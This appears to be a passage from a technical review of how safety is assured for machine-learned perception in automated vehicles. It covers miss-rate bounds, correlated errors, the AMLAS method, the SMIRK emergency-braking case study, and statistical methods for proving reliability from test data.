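Most of the difference comes from the crowded scenes, which account for 89% of the bound although they make up at most 4.3% of scenes. The detector missed cars slightly less often in crowded scenes, though the team had assumed it would miss more. It had three misses in 67 frames, a rate of 0.045. With so few frames, the margin for sampling error more than doubles that rate, to 0.110. Under the binomial formula, this increase makes 14 misses about 20,000 times more likely, raising the probability from roughly 10<sup>−7</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−3</sup>.

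If the team had labelled 1,479 crowded frames instead of 67 and measured the same rate, the bound for the whole encounter would have fallen to about a ninth of its value with no change to the detector. A risk budget helps developers find such improvements. A developer who looked only at the total might have spent months retraining the network, when the cheapest improvement was to label more pictures of busy streets.

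The team guessed that crowding makes detection hard, but the data didn't support this. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reuse the stopped-car example for a camera detector but learn the conditions from data. Their method groups frames by properties such as weather, type of street, time of day and image contrast, and produces readable rules for where the detector is reliable. One group might be clear weather on a city street in daytime with a contrast of 0.67. The share of misperceptions in each group then goes into the safety case. This should work better than guessing, but if engineers pick the groups with the fewest errors, some of those groups will have had few errors by chance. Engineers should therefore measure the final rates on frames that weren't used to pick the groups.

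### From a target to a requirement

Engineers can also start from a crash limit and calculate the miss rate it allows. Suppose they allow this hazard to cause at most one crash per million miles. The car meets about 3.2 million stopped cars over that distance, so the probability of a crash per encounter has to stay below 3.1 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Solving the binomial formula for p gives 4.9%, so the detector must miss the car ahead in no more than 4.9% of frames, in ordinary and crowded scenes alike. A supplier can test a detector against that number, and a reviewer can check its derivation, whereas the 95% in the four-node pedestrian example came without one.

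The 4.9% holds only for this tracker. If engineers changed the tracker to drop a car after four consecutive misses instead of nine, nine misses in total would be enough to fit the pattern. With the same detector, the bound for ordinary scenes would rise about 900 times, from 1.15 × 10<sup>−5</sup> to about 0.01. The engineers might have good reasons for the change, since a tracker that allows more misses also keeps reporting cars after they have left. A supplier's promise about the detector is therefore of little use without a promise from the carmaker about the tracker, and contracts between components are meant to record both.

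Retraining the detector is easier to deal with. The scenarios, patterns and test sets can stay the same, and engineers measure the new miss rates and recompute the results that depend on them. One exception, which Salay and colleagues mention, is when the planner avoids busy roads because the old detector did badly there. A new detector may then change where the car drives, and so how often it encounters each scenario.

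None of this determines how much of the whole car's crash limit the detector should get. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) combines failure rates for perception with failure rates for the driving policy, the part that decides what the car does. In one set of its simulated experiments, the policy fails at a rate between 10<sup>−6</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup> even when perception has detected the hazard correctly and in time. These failures dominate the result because a crash through perception requires both perception and the policy to fail on the same hazard, which is rare. This would justify giving the detector a small share of the limit and working more on the policy if the failure rates were realistic, but they were chosen rather than measured, and perception failures were made rare. The model also lets the policy avoid a crash after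 many of those failures, whereas the stopped-car example counts 14 misses as a certain crash.

Developers can train for system-level safety as well as test for it. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) turns safety rules for the whole system into scores and uses them to reward a perception model during fine-tuning. In simulation, the resulting systems were safer than those with conventionally trained models. Such an improvement could easily fail to show up in ordinary accuracy scores.

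### When misses come together

A detector that misses one frame in twenty can meet a target of one crash per million miles only because 14 misses in 55 frames are very unlikely if misses are independent. Salay and colleagues think this assumption is appropriate for typical cars but doubt it for unusual ones. A detector that misses an unusual car in one frame will probably miss it in every later frame too.

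Suppose the detector misses one stopped car in 1,000, perhaps a low trailer or a car with a mattress on the roof, and misses it in every frame. The probability of a crash is then at least 0.001 per encounter. That is ten times the bound the team calculated, or a crash every 500 km. The frame-by-frame test would hardly show the problem, because these cars would add only one or two misses to the 1,479 ordinary frames.

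In the extreme case, the detector misses the same 5.2% of cars in every frame and never misses the others. Its measured miss rate per frame is still 0.052, but the car using it crashes about every 10 km. If misses were independent between frames, the same miss rate would give more than 800,000 km between crashes.

Engineers can avoid the assumption altogether, at a price. Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, holds however the misses cluster:

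P(at least 14 misses in 55 frames) ≤ 55 × p ÷ 14

With this formula, the target of one crash per million miles requires a miss rate of about one frame in 13 million, compared with one in twenty under the binomial formula. No detector comes close to one in 13 million on real streets, so engineers have to find out how misses actually cluster.

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues had already encountered this problem in a simpler braking example in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020). They separate conditions sufficient for the car's safety from those that are only necessary. In their example, the car collides if the detector misses an object in k + 1 frames.

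The sufficient condition assumes the worst case, in which the detector misses an object in every frame or in none. The probability of a collision can then be as high as the lowest single-frame miss probability. If that probability is 0.001 and the car meets an object every 100 km, it collides at most once per 100,000 km, however the misses cluster.

For the necessary condition they assume independence, the most optimistic case they consider, so the probability of a collision is the miss probability raised to the power k + 1. In an invented example with five frames, 0.25<sup>5</sup> is about 0.001, so a detector that misses more than a quarter of frames can't meet the same target even on this assumption. A miss rate below 0.1% is good enough and one above 25% is too high. Between those values, the miss rate alone doesn't show whether the car is safe.

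Vaicenavicius and colleagues advise assuming that errors close together in time are positively dependent, meaning that one miss makes the next more likely. If so, the binomial formula in the stopped-car example is optimistic because it treats errors as independent, and engineers can use it to reject a detector but not to approve one. Salay and colleagues made several cautious assumptions elsewhere, such as a stopped car at every intersection, but nobody has shown that these outweigh the optimistic assumption of independence.

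The proposed remedy is a separate formula for unusual cars. To use it, engineers would need to know how common such cars are. Sales figures don't provide this, because the relevant cars are the ones this detector never finds, and that group may change when the detector is retrained. The way misses cluster may therefore change too, which weakens the claim that retraining changes only the miss rates at the bottom of the argument.

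The same difficulty comes up in aviation. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a requirement for a system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The network gets 12 images of each sign, and downstream software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. By the binomial formula, the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images, which Pai tightens to 10%. The 12.4% depends on the choice of six detections. By Pai's figures, requiring seven would lower it to about 9%, and requiring five would raise it to about 18%. Requiring fewer detections would also let more false alarms through, but Pai leaves those to future work.

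Pai concedes that the 12 images aren't independent, since they show the same scene moments apart, but argues that engineers may still use the binomial formula to set the requirement, though not to verify that the network meets it. The distinction is sensible, but it means that meeting the single-image requirement proves very little. A network could miss all 12 images of one sign in ten and none of the others. Its miss rate per image would be exactly 10%, as required, yet it would miss signs 500 times as often as the safety assessment allows. Pai's list of requirements also includes the original limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, which this network would fail. Testers have to check that limit on whole approaches, counting missed signs instead of missed images.

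Whole approaches are much scarcer than frames. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, trained groups of PointPillars networks on the public benchmarks KITTI and nuScenes. They set a limit on the share of false detections and met it by discarding detections on which the networks were too uncertain. They then tested whether an uncertainty cut-off chosen in one condition still met the limit in another.

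When Patel and Jung counted every frame as independent, some cut-offs failed when moved from near to far objects, from clear weather to rain, or between the two benchmarks, each with its own trained detector. The cut-offs that still passed discarded most of the correct detections, so the planner would have lost most of the real cars. Patel and Jung therefore also report the share of correct detections that the cut-off keeps. Their results support ISCaP's separate bound for each condition, since a rate from clear weather isn't evidence about rain.

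But frames from one recording aren't independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither benchmark had enough to show that a detector met any of the limits. The 1,546 frames used for the stopped-car figures also came from KITTI.

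## What has to be shown about the model and its data?

A requirement such as "miss the car ahead in no more than 4.9% of frames" sets a target. Engineers still have to train a network that meets it, and a reviewer needs reasons to trust the test result. A measured miss rate of 4% is weak evidence that the network meets the target if the test pictures are near-copies of the training pictures, or if the people who labelled the test pictures overlooked the same cars as the detector.

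Researchers at the University of York developed Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for supplying those reasons. They published it as guidance in 2021, and Paterson and colleagues later described it in a journal article. AMLAS applies to models trained on labelled examples before deployment, as most object detectors are.

### The six stages of AMLAS

| Stage | What the engineers do | What they must produce |
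|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the component's role, the car around it and the ODD | Safety requirements for the component that don't yet mention machine learning |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate these into something measurable on a trained model | Performance and robustness requirements, checked by expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | Decide what the data must contain, then collect and check them | Data requirements with a justification, three separate data sets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results |
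| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one | The model, a log of design decisions with reasons, and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on data that its developers never used | Verification results and a justification of the test data |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model in the real system | A log of assumptions about hardware and inputs, and integration test results |

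Each stage also produces a piece of the safety argument. AMLAS provides templates in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks for project details, and the completed templates together form the component's safety case. Borg and colleagues count 34 documents, data sets and other items in a full case. Teams can go back to earlier stages. For example, if verification shows that a detector fails in fog, they may have to rewrite a requirement or collect more pictures taken in fog.

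The scoping stage assumes that the safety engineers for the whole car have given the component the right requirements. AMLAS doesn't test this assumption, so a team can complete all six stages perfectly for a requirement that is too weak. The linking argument described in the previous section therefore has to come from outside AMLAS.

Stage 2 can also go wrong. Paterson and colleagues describe a stop-sign detector that must find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They combine this with limits on false detections and position errors into one requirement for the trained model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. But a detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false detections, and never finds the other 10%, has an average precision of 0.90. It passes, although it can never reach 95%. Paterson and colleagues present the number as an illustration and say that engineers must show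 that their threshold secures the original requirements, which nobody could do for 0.90.

Stage 3 uses three data sets because developers learn from their own tests. They train on the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data. If they try enough candidates, one may do well on the internal test data partly by luck. A separate team therefore keeps the verification data from them until they consider the model ready for release.

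Engineers can also prove some properties mathematically, for example that a small change to a picture won't change the network's answer. Paterson and colleagues concede that such proofs don't yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

Evidence gathered before deployment may no longer apply afterward. A car's computer may need a lighter version of the network, which stores numbers with fewer digits and can be less accurate. The team then has to repeat the verification tests on that computer.

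### Four demands on the data

Under AMLAS, the data must meet four demands:

- **Relevant:** the data resemble what the component will receive in use. The pictures come from a similar camera in a similar position, on the kind of road where the car will drive.
- **Complete:** the data cover the conditions in the ODD that could affect the detector, such as rain, glare or partly hidden pedestrians.
- **Balanced:** each class has enough examples. A data set with one wheelchair user among 100,000 pedestrians includes wheelchair users, but a network will hardly learn to recognise them from it.
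- **Accurate:** the labels and measurements are correct, for example because each box contains the whole pedestrian and little else.

The number of combinations that a complete dataset must cover quickly becomes large. For the stop sign, Paterson and colleagues list four levels of rain, four of fog, four settings for glare, and three each for ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations for one type of sign, and they require the data to include samples of every combination that can occur.

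Verification data don't have to be balanced or complete. To find weaknesses, testers should deliberately include more difficult cases than occur on the road, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. The failure rate on such a set is a poor estimate of the failure rate on the road, which is the figure a risk budget uses. A team that wants to find weaknesses and also estimate the road failure rate has to keep the difficult cases separate from a representative sample.

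*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) checked a public data set against demands of this kind. They imagined a car approaching a British pedestrian crossing in daylight, and trained a detector on JAAD, a collection of street videos from North America and Eastern Europe.

JAAD met the requirements for image format and camera position. It failed most of the others or lacked the information needed to check them. The videos contained no British crossings, fog, running pedestrians, people with visible disabilities or people carrying umbrellas. No images showed the effect of a worn or scratched lens. There was little information about how the labellers had checked their bounding boxes.

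The most serious gap concerned distance. The car had to recognise pedestrians from 50 metres away to stop comfortably, but most people in the videos were much closer. The detector also did worst on small figures. Its miss rate, which Gauerhof and colleagues averaged over different settings for false detections, was 47% for unobstructed pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall and 8% for those between 100 and 200 pixels. Small figures are harder to detect anyway, so the training data may not be the whole cause. Still, a developer who looked only at the size of the data set would have had no reason to expect a problem at that distance.

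### SMIRK, a complete case for a simple world

Borg and colleagues completed all six stages for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. A group of Swedish research institutes and companies worked on it for two years and published the code, the data and the entire safety case.

They kept the ODD as small as they could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The ODD includes only upright pedestrians, so the system isn't meant to recognise someone lying on the road.

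SMIRK decides whether to brake in these steps:

1. A radar detects an object and calculates when the car would hit it. The remaining steps follow only if that is less than four seconds away.
2. A camera image goes to YOLOv5, a widely available object detector that Borg and colleagues trained to find pedestrians.
3. If YOLOv5 finds one, a second network, called an autoencoder, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
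4. A few fixed rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the detection passes all the checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

An autoencoder compresses a picture into far fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to do this well for pictures like those it trained on, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt picture suggests that the original is unlike the training data. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole camera image. That worked for big changes such as nightfall, but a traffic cone fills too little of the image to affect the result noticeably. They then gave it only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. The autoencoder still couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people at less than 10 metres, so they switched it off at that range.

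All the pictures came from the simulator, whose catalogue has only eight human figures. Borg and colleagues assigned three to training (a man in casual clothes, a businessman and a woman in business casual dress), two to internal testing and three to verification (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker). They used five geometric shapes as objects the car shouldn't brake for. Of these shapes, only the cylinder appeared in the training data for the detector and the autoencoder.

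This division gave the verification team figures that the networks had never seen, but it made completeness and balance harder to achieve. Borg and colleagues checked the balance across all eight figures together and found that children made up 12.5%, close to their 12% share of pedestrian deaths in Sweden. But the training data contained no children. With only eight figures, a team can't include every type of person in training and also keep unfamiliar people for the final test.

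### What the verification found

Engineers from a company that hadn't developed the model tested it on 208,884 images. They measured the detector alone and then together with the autoencoder:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
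| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component met every requirement.

That conclusion depends on which version of the last limit in the table applies. The written requirement allows the component to miss a pedestrian in more than one image in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the test allowed 3%. The detector alone meets the written requirement. With the autoencoder added, the result was 2.3%, which passes the test but fails the written requirement.

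The autoencoder was there for a good reason. Without it, the detector mistook too many shapes for people. Within 80 metres, it reduced the number of false positives from 330 to 23, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections, nine for every false positive it removed. All of these rejected detections were within 50 metres, where misses rose from 165 to 2,927. (One table gives 2,972, which is the number within 80 metres.)

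Nearly all the rejected detections were of one figure, a construction worker. Misses of men rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of women rose only from 74 to 87. The "men" in the verification data were all this same construction worker and the "women" all the same businesswoman, so these counts aren't evidence of a difference between the sexes. The most likely explanation is that the autoencoder was trained on people in casual and business clothes, and work clothes differed too much from its training data.

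Based on the published counts, the component missed the worker in between 8% and 9% of his images within 50 metres. This exceeded the 7% limit, but the average miss rate of 3.2% at that distance hid it. Borg and colleagues examined children separately, as the most troublesome group, and found that the component missed them in only 0.81% of images within 50 metres. Children accounted for more misses in total, but mostly beyond 80 metres, outside the range of the requirements.

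The detector also did poorly on pedestrians at the edge of the picture. It missed 165 of the 1,031 whose bounding boxes touched the edge, or 16%, and the autoencoder raised the miss rate to 22%. Borg and colleagues list these misses in a log of known errors, as AMLAS prescribes.

Whether the component meets its requirements for such groups depends on how one reads the requirements. The 7% applies to all pedestrians together, but SMIRK also has a requirement to recognise pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance". In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues expect the detector to reach its performance target throughout the listed range of rain, fog and glare. If Borg and colleagues had treated appearance the same way, the component would have failed because of the construction worker.

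The internal tests did not reveal this problem, where the autoencoder added only 21 misses on those 139,526 images. The verification team found it because they had a figure in unfamiliar clothes. This is a strong argument for keeping verification data separate, although it would be stronger if the result had led to a change in the autoencoder.

### From images to braking

Borg and colleagues also ran the whole system in the simulator. The pedestrian scenarios had 2,430 combinations of starting position, distance, appearance, walking speed, direction and car speed. They chose 25 scenarios so that every pair of settings, such as "child" with "fast car", appeared at least once. Another 13 scenarios contained shapes. They then repeated all 38 with small random changes.

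The car never braked for a shape. In all 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it began to brake as early as it could, at the first image after the radar's four-second warning. It still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started only 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the collision. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting them.

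Both scenarios count as passes, because the system requirement was to start braking when a collision is imminent, and the car did. No detector could have triggered the braking earlier. But in the second scenario the car lost almost no speed, which is odd, because in the other the same brakes removed nearly 8 metres per second within 15 metres. A faster detector wouldn't explain or fix that, so the brakes and the simulator deserve a closer look.

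The braking tests are too few to rule out a failure to brake for the construction worker. If the autoencoder rejects an object once, SMIRK ignores it from then on, even if later images look normal, so a rejection in the first image can keep the car from braking at all. At speeds below about 45 km/h, the four-second warning for a standing pedestrian comes within 50 metres, where the autoencoder rejected the worker most often. The car braked in all eight runs that included him, which were four of the 25 scenarios and four of the repeats. But if the autoencoder rejected him in one encounter in eleven, eight runs would still all succeed nearly half the time.

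This rule also doesn't fit the requirement about sequences of five images. Borg and colleagues adapted that requirement from Gauerhof and colleagues, who allowed one miss in five because a later component in their car ignored changes that lasted a single frame. In SMIRK, a single rejection is permanent, so a miss that was harmless in the earlier car could be fatal.

### Where the limits came from

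The other limits have similar origins. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and earlier research on monitoring neural networks inspired the limits on misses and false positives. The four-second warning comes from the system that SMIRK's design is based on. Borg and colleagues checked some of these values, for instance by calculating braking distances for different speeds, but they didn't derive any of them from a permitted number of crashes.

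Braking distance can justify a detection range, but no such calculation supports the 7%. Gauerhof and colleagues say that a car at 60 km/h needs about 50 metres to stop if it loses 20 km/h every second. It would actually stop in three seconds and 25 metres. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in that time without slowing down. The mistake errs on the side of caution. Even at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the same braking would take only 34 metres, plus whatever the car covers before the brakes respond, so 50 metres is a reasonable distance at which to demand good detection.

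A defender of SMIRK could say that 7% is lenient but still useful to pedestrians. SMIRK assists a human driver, who can still brake when it misses someone, as in a car without the system. But if SMIRK brakes hard for a cone, it creates a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist and that the driver can do nothing about. Borg and colleagues reflected this in their hazard analysis, where they rated a missed pedestrian as more severe than unnecessary braking but much easier for the driver to control. On that view, losing nine correct detections to remove one false positive could be worth it.

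That defence does not apply to a car without a driver, because nobody would be there to notice the construction worker. The same detector with the same test results would need a different safety case. Even for driver assistance, the nine-to-one trade-off between errors should come from an estimate of how many people each kind of error would injure. SMIRK's case contains no such estimate, so a reviewer can confirm that the component more or less meets its limits, but not that meeting them makes it safe.

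The synthetic data limit the conclusion further. The car stood still while the simulator recorded the images for training and verification. Only scripted objects appeared on the road, so the evidence that SMIRK avoids unnecessary braking covers cones, cubes and a few other shapes, but not post boxes, road signs or deer. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

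They also found that companies were very reluctant to have their names connected with anything that might suggest liability. The project largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what. That may be acceptable in a research demonstration if it allows everything to be published, but a reviewer of a real safety case would want to know who had approved the 3%.

### From cause to crash

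Simon Burton's *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* makes SMIRK's results easier to interpret. The model traces an error back to an insufficiency and its cause. It also follows the error through later processing steps, which may catch it. If they don't, the error becomes a failure of the whole machine learning system, which includes those steps.

For the construction worker, the probable cause is a training set with only three people in it. The insufficiency is that the autoencoder can't reconstruct an image of someone in work clothes, and the triggering condition is a construction worker within 50 metres. Burton's model places the check on unfamiliar input in the later processing that is supposed to catch errors, but in SMIRK that check caused most of the errors. A safety case therefore needs evidence about the safeguard as well as the detector, including the correct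 detections that the safeguard rejects.

Burton also states what it means for a component to be acceptably safe. A set of assumptions describes the conditions of use, and a set of guarantees describes what the component must do under them. The condition is:

P(the guarantees hold, given that the assumptions hold) ≥ acceptance criterion

This probability has to weight every input by how often it occurs in the ODD. Nobody knows those frequencies exactly, so testers use a measured failure rate instead:

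failure rate = test inputs that meet the assumptions but break a guarantee ÷ all test inputs that meet the assumptions

The measured rate counts every test input equally. It matches the true rate only if each kind of situation appears in the test set about as often as it does on the road, or if failures are equally likely in every kind of situation. SMIRK's verification set meets neither condition. A third of its pedestrians are construction workers, because one of the three pedestrian figures the team assigned to verification happened to be a construction worker.

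The published counts suggest that the component would miss about 0.6% of pedestrians within 50 metres on a road where nobody wears work clothes, and nearly 9% next to a construction site. The reported 3.2% depends on the simulator's mix of pedestrians with and without work clothes. This is a good reason to report a separate rate for each group and then combine the rates using an estimate of how common each group is, as the risk budget in ISCaP does.

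Burton argues that direct measurement will usually not be enough, because testers can try only a tiny part of what a camera might see. The stricter the permitted failure rate, the more precise the measurement has to be. Other evidence should show how the network's weaknesses arise and how well the later processing contains them. If a team knows that unfamiliar clothes cause the rejections, it can deliberately test ten kinds of work clothes instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. It can also predict that police uniforms and rain capes may cause the same problem, which it could not learn from a failure rate alone.

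Burton expects teams to repeat this several times, and accepts that for many applications they may not find a convincing argument unless they narrow the system's use. For SMIRK, that could mean excluding roads with construction sites, even though people stand in the road there.

### Larger systems and other fields

SMIRK's developers had the advantage of building the system and its safety case together, although they started the formal work only after some prototyping. In *Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving*, Kochanthara and colleagues (2023) examined a much larger existing system, the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform. They derived 58 safety requirements for driving on a Dutch highway and found that Apollo met 38 of them at the design level. It met all the requirements for traditional software but failed most of those specific to machine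 learning.

Apollo met 38 requirements and failed to meet 20, and the pattern supports the case for a method like AMLAS, because competent software engineering didn't produce the evidence about learned parts as a by-product. These results don't show how often Apollo would crash or whether it is safe, since a sound design can still perform badly.

Teams have also used AMLAS outside road transport. Paterson and colleagues mention a wildfire alert system, where the two main hazards are a missed fire and a false alarm, much like SMIRK's missed pedestrian and unnecessary braking. For the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, the first two stages were the hardest. An unsafe treatment is harder to recognise than a missed pedestrian, so doctors, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments would be unsafe before anyone could write a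 requirement.

Users of a deployed system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer encountered a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. A test that checked only the classifications would not have detected this error. The team had to return to the hazard analysis, which provides input to the first stage of AMLAS.

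Paterson and colleagues welcome independent applications such as SMIRK. They leave some important questions open, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the four demands on data in terms of safety. The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards instead of labelled answers, but they still think AMLAS needs adapting for reinforcement learning. They wrote the method mainly for conventional models such as image classifiers, not for generative ones such as large language models.

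## How much can test data prove about a component?

In the ISCaP template, nearly every step from the crash limit down to the detector is arithmetic. Salay and colleagues generalise from examples only in the lowest claims, such as "the detector misses the car ahead in at most 4.9% of frames", which test results have to support. If the test results don't support those claims, the arithmetic can't show that the system meets the crash limit.

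### The rule of three

Suppose a detector goes through N encounters with stopped cars and never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>N</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ N

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the detector fails once, testers need about 47,000 encounters, and if it fails twice, about 63,000.

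With an encounter every 500 metres, 30,000 encounters take only 15,000 km of driving. But a limit of one crash per million miles allows a failure rate of 3.1 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per encounter. Showing that takes almost ten million encounters, or three million miles, the driving that component testing was supposed to avoid. The remaining advantage is that testers can record the drive once and replay it to test a new detector.

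*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates what it would cost to gather direct evidence about fatal crashes in Germany. The estimate starts from one death per 250 million km of human driving. Its most favourable case assumes that automated cars must be ten times safer, that perception is allowed to account for half of the remaining risk, and that one labelled frame every 10 metres is enough. Testers would still need 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them at the German minimum wage would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of the country's GDP in 2019.

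### Why a frame isn't a trial

Each encounter in the stopped-car example lasts 55 frames, so it's tempting to count 55 trials instead of one. But misses in neighbouring frames tend to come together. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much the extra frames are worth:

effective number of trials = number of frames ÷ (1 + (frames per encounter − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same encounter. The 55 frames count as 55 trials if r is 0, about two if r is 0.5, and one if r is 1.

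When Patel and Jung tested their uncertainty cut-offs, 168 of 240 tests were conclusive if they counted frames, but only 5 were if they counted whole recordings. Their nuScenes test data contained 67 recordings, of which 9 to 12 showed rain. Even 12 rainy recordings with no false detections would show only that fewer than 22% of such recordings contain a false detection.

Neighbouring frames also cause a problem if a team assigns frames to training and testing at random. Consecutive labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same objects from almost the same position. One can end up in the training data and its near-copy in the test data, which ISO/PAS 8800 lists as a lack of independence. Teams should therefore split the data by recording.

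### The operational profile

The operational profile describes how often each condition occurs in use. Suppose a detector fails in 1 of 100,000 dry encounters and 1 of 1,000 rainy ones. It fails about twice per 100,000 encounters in a city where 1% of encounters happen in rain, and about 31 times per 100,000 in a city where 30% do. Even a large test with a flawless method in the dry city would underestimate the wet city's failure rate by a factor of about 15.

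Summary scores may not show that false detections have increased under new conditions. When Patel and Jung applied a clear-weather cut-off to recordings made in rain, the average share of false detections per frame rose from 9% to 17%. Yet a common measure of how well the uncertainty value separates correct from false detections improved slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. A reviewer who saw only that measure would have expected no problem. The rainy recordings also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the changes.

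If a detector meets its limit in both dry weather and rain, it meets the limit for any mixture of the two, provided that each kind of weather looks the same in use as in the test. Testers can also accept a looser bound for a rare condition. Three hundred encounters in rain without a failure put the failure rate in rain below 1%. If 1% of encounters are rainy, rain adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate, but if 30% are, it adds up to 3 in 1,000. The safety case should therefore state the assumed mix of conditions next to the bound, so that a carmaker can recalculate the overall rate before selling the car in a wetter country.

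### Estimating reliability cell by cell

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, include the profile in the estimate itself. Their method is for classifiers and has four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell has the same correct label.
2. Estimate from operational data how often an input falls into each cell.
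3. Feed the model random inputs from each cell and record the share it gets wrong.
4. Combine the results:

failure rate = sum over all cells of P(input falls into the cell) × P(error in that cell)

They first tried it on artificial points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The estimated failure rate was 0.49%, and the 97.5% upper bound was also 0.49%, which looks far too tight. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives 0.88% with the variance they list, 0.000004. Either the "variance" column contains standard deviations, or they didn't take the square root of the variance when calculating the bound.

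The estimate is also well below the 1.8% error that the same model made on ordinary test data. Part of the reason may be how the method treats cells that contain no collected data. Nobody knows the correct label there, so Dong and colleagues use the majority vote of the model's own answers. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method counts no errors. They state this assumption openly, but it hides the kind of failure that a safety case most needs to find, where a model is consistently wrong on inputs unlike any in the collected data.

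Images have too many cells to check them all, so Dong and colleagues compress the images with an autoencoder, estimate the profile on the compressed versions and check only a random sample of cells. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, checking each cell took nearly seven seconds. Developers could use the result in a safety case to claim a failure rate for a classifier under a stated profile, with a list of assumptions that reviewers can challenge individually. Making the same kind of claim for a detector that finds pedestrians in a full street scene would take considerably more work.

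### Counting what assessors already believe

The rule of three does not account for what assessors knew before the test. A team with a careful development process and years of experience with similar detectors has some reason to expect a low failure rate. Bayesian inference combines this expectation, called a prior, with the test results.

"95% confidence" has different meanings in classical and Bayesian statistics, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. In the classical sense, a detector whose failure rate is above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure. In the Bayesian sense, there is a 95% probability that the detector's failure rate is below the bound.

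A complete prior gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. It then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit this belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies CBI to automated vehicles.

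Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a detector fails in at most 1 of 100,000 encounters, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails in at most 1 of 10,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000. The odds that the detector is good enough start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each encounter without a failure multiplies the odds by about 1.00009, so the assessor needs about 8,300 clean encounters (ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ 0.00009) instead of 30,000.

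| Prior confidence in at most 1 failure in 100,000 | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts 95% confident doesn't need to test anything, while one who starts at 50% needs more encounters than the rule of three requires. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time examining the basis for the prior. Following AMLAS justifies some confidence, but nobody has measured what fraction of detectors developed that way fail less than once in 100,000 encounters.

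A single failure removes the saving. The belief "at most 1 in 100,000" allows a failure rate of zero, and the least favourable prior places that belief entirely on zero. A failure rules out zero, so no confidence remains. Assessors avoid this by also stating the lowest failure rate they believe the detector could have. If that is 1 in a million, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 54,000 encounters after one failure, compared with 47,000 under the classical calculation.

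CBI can also drop the assumption that trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a separate failure probability for runs that follow a failure. Assessors must state how confident they are that one failure raises or lowers the chance of another. This suits consecutive encounters on the same road, where one failure in fog makes the next more likely.

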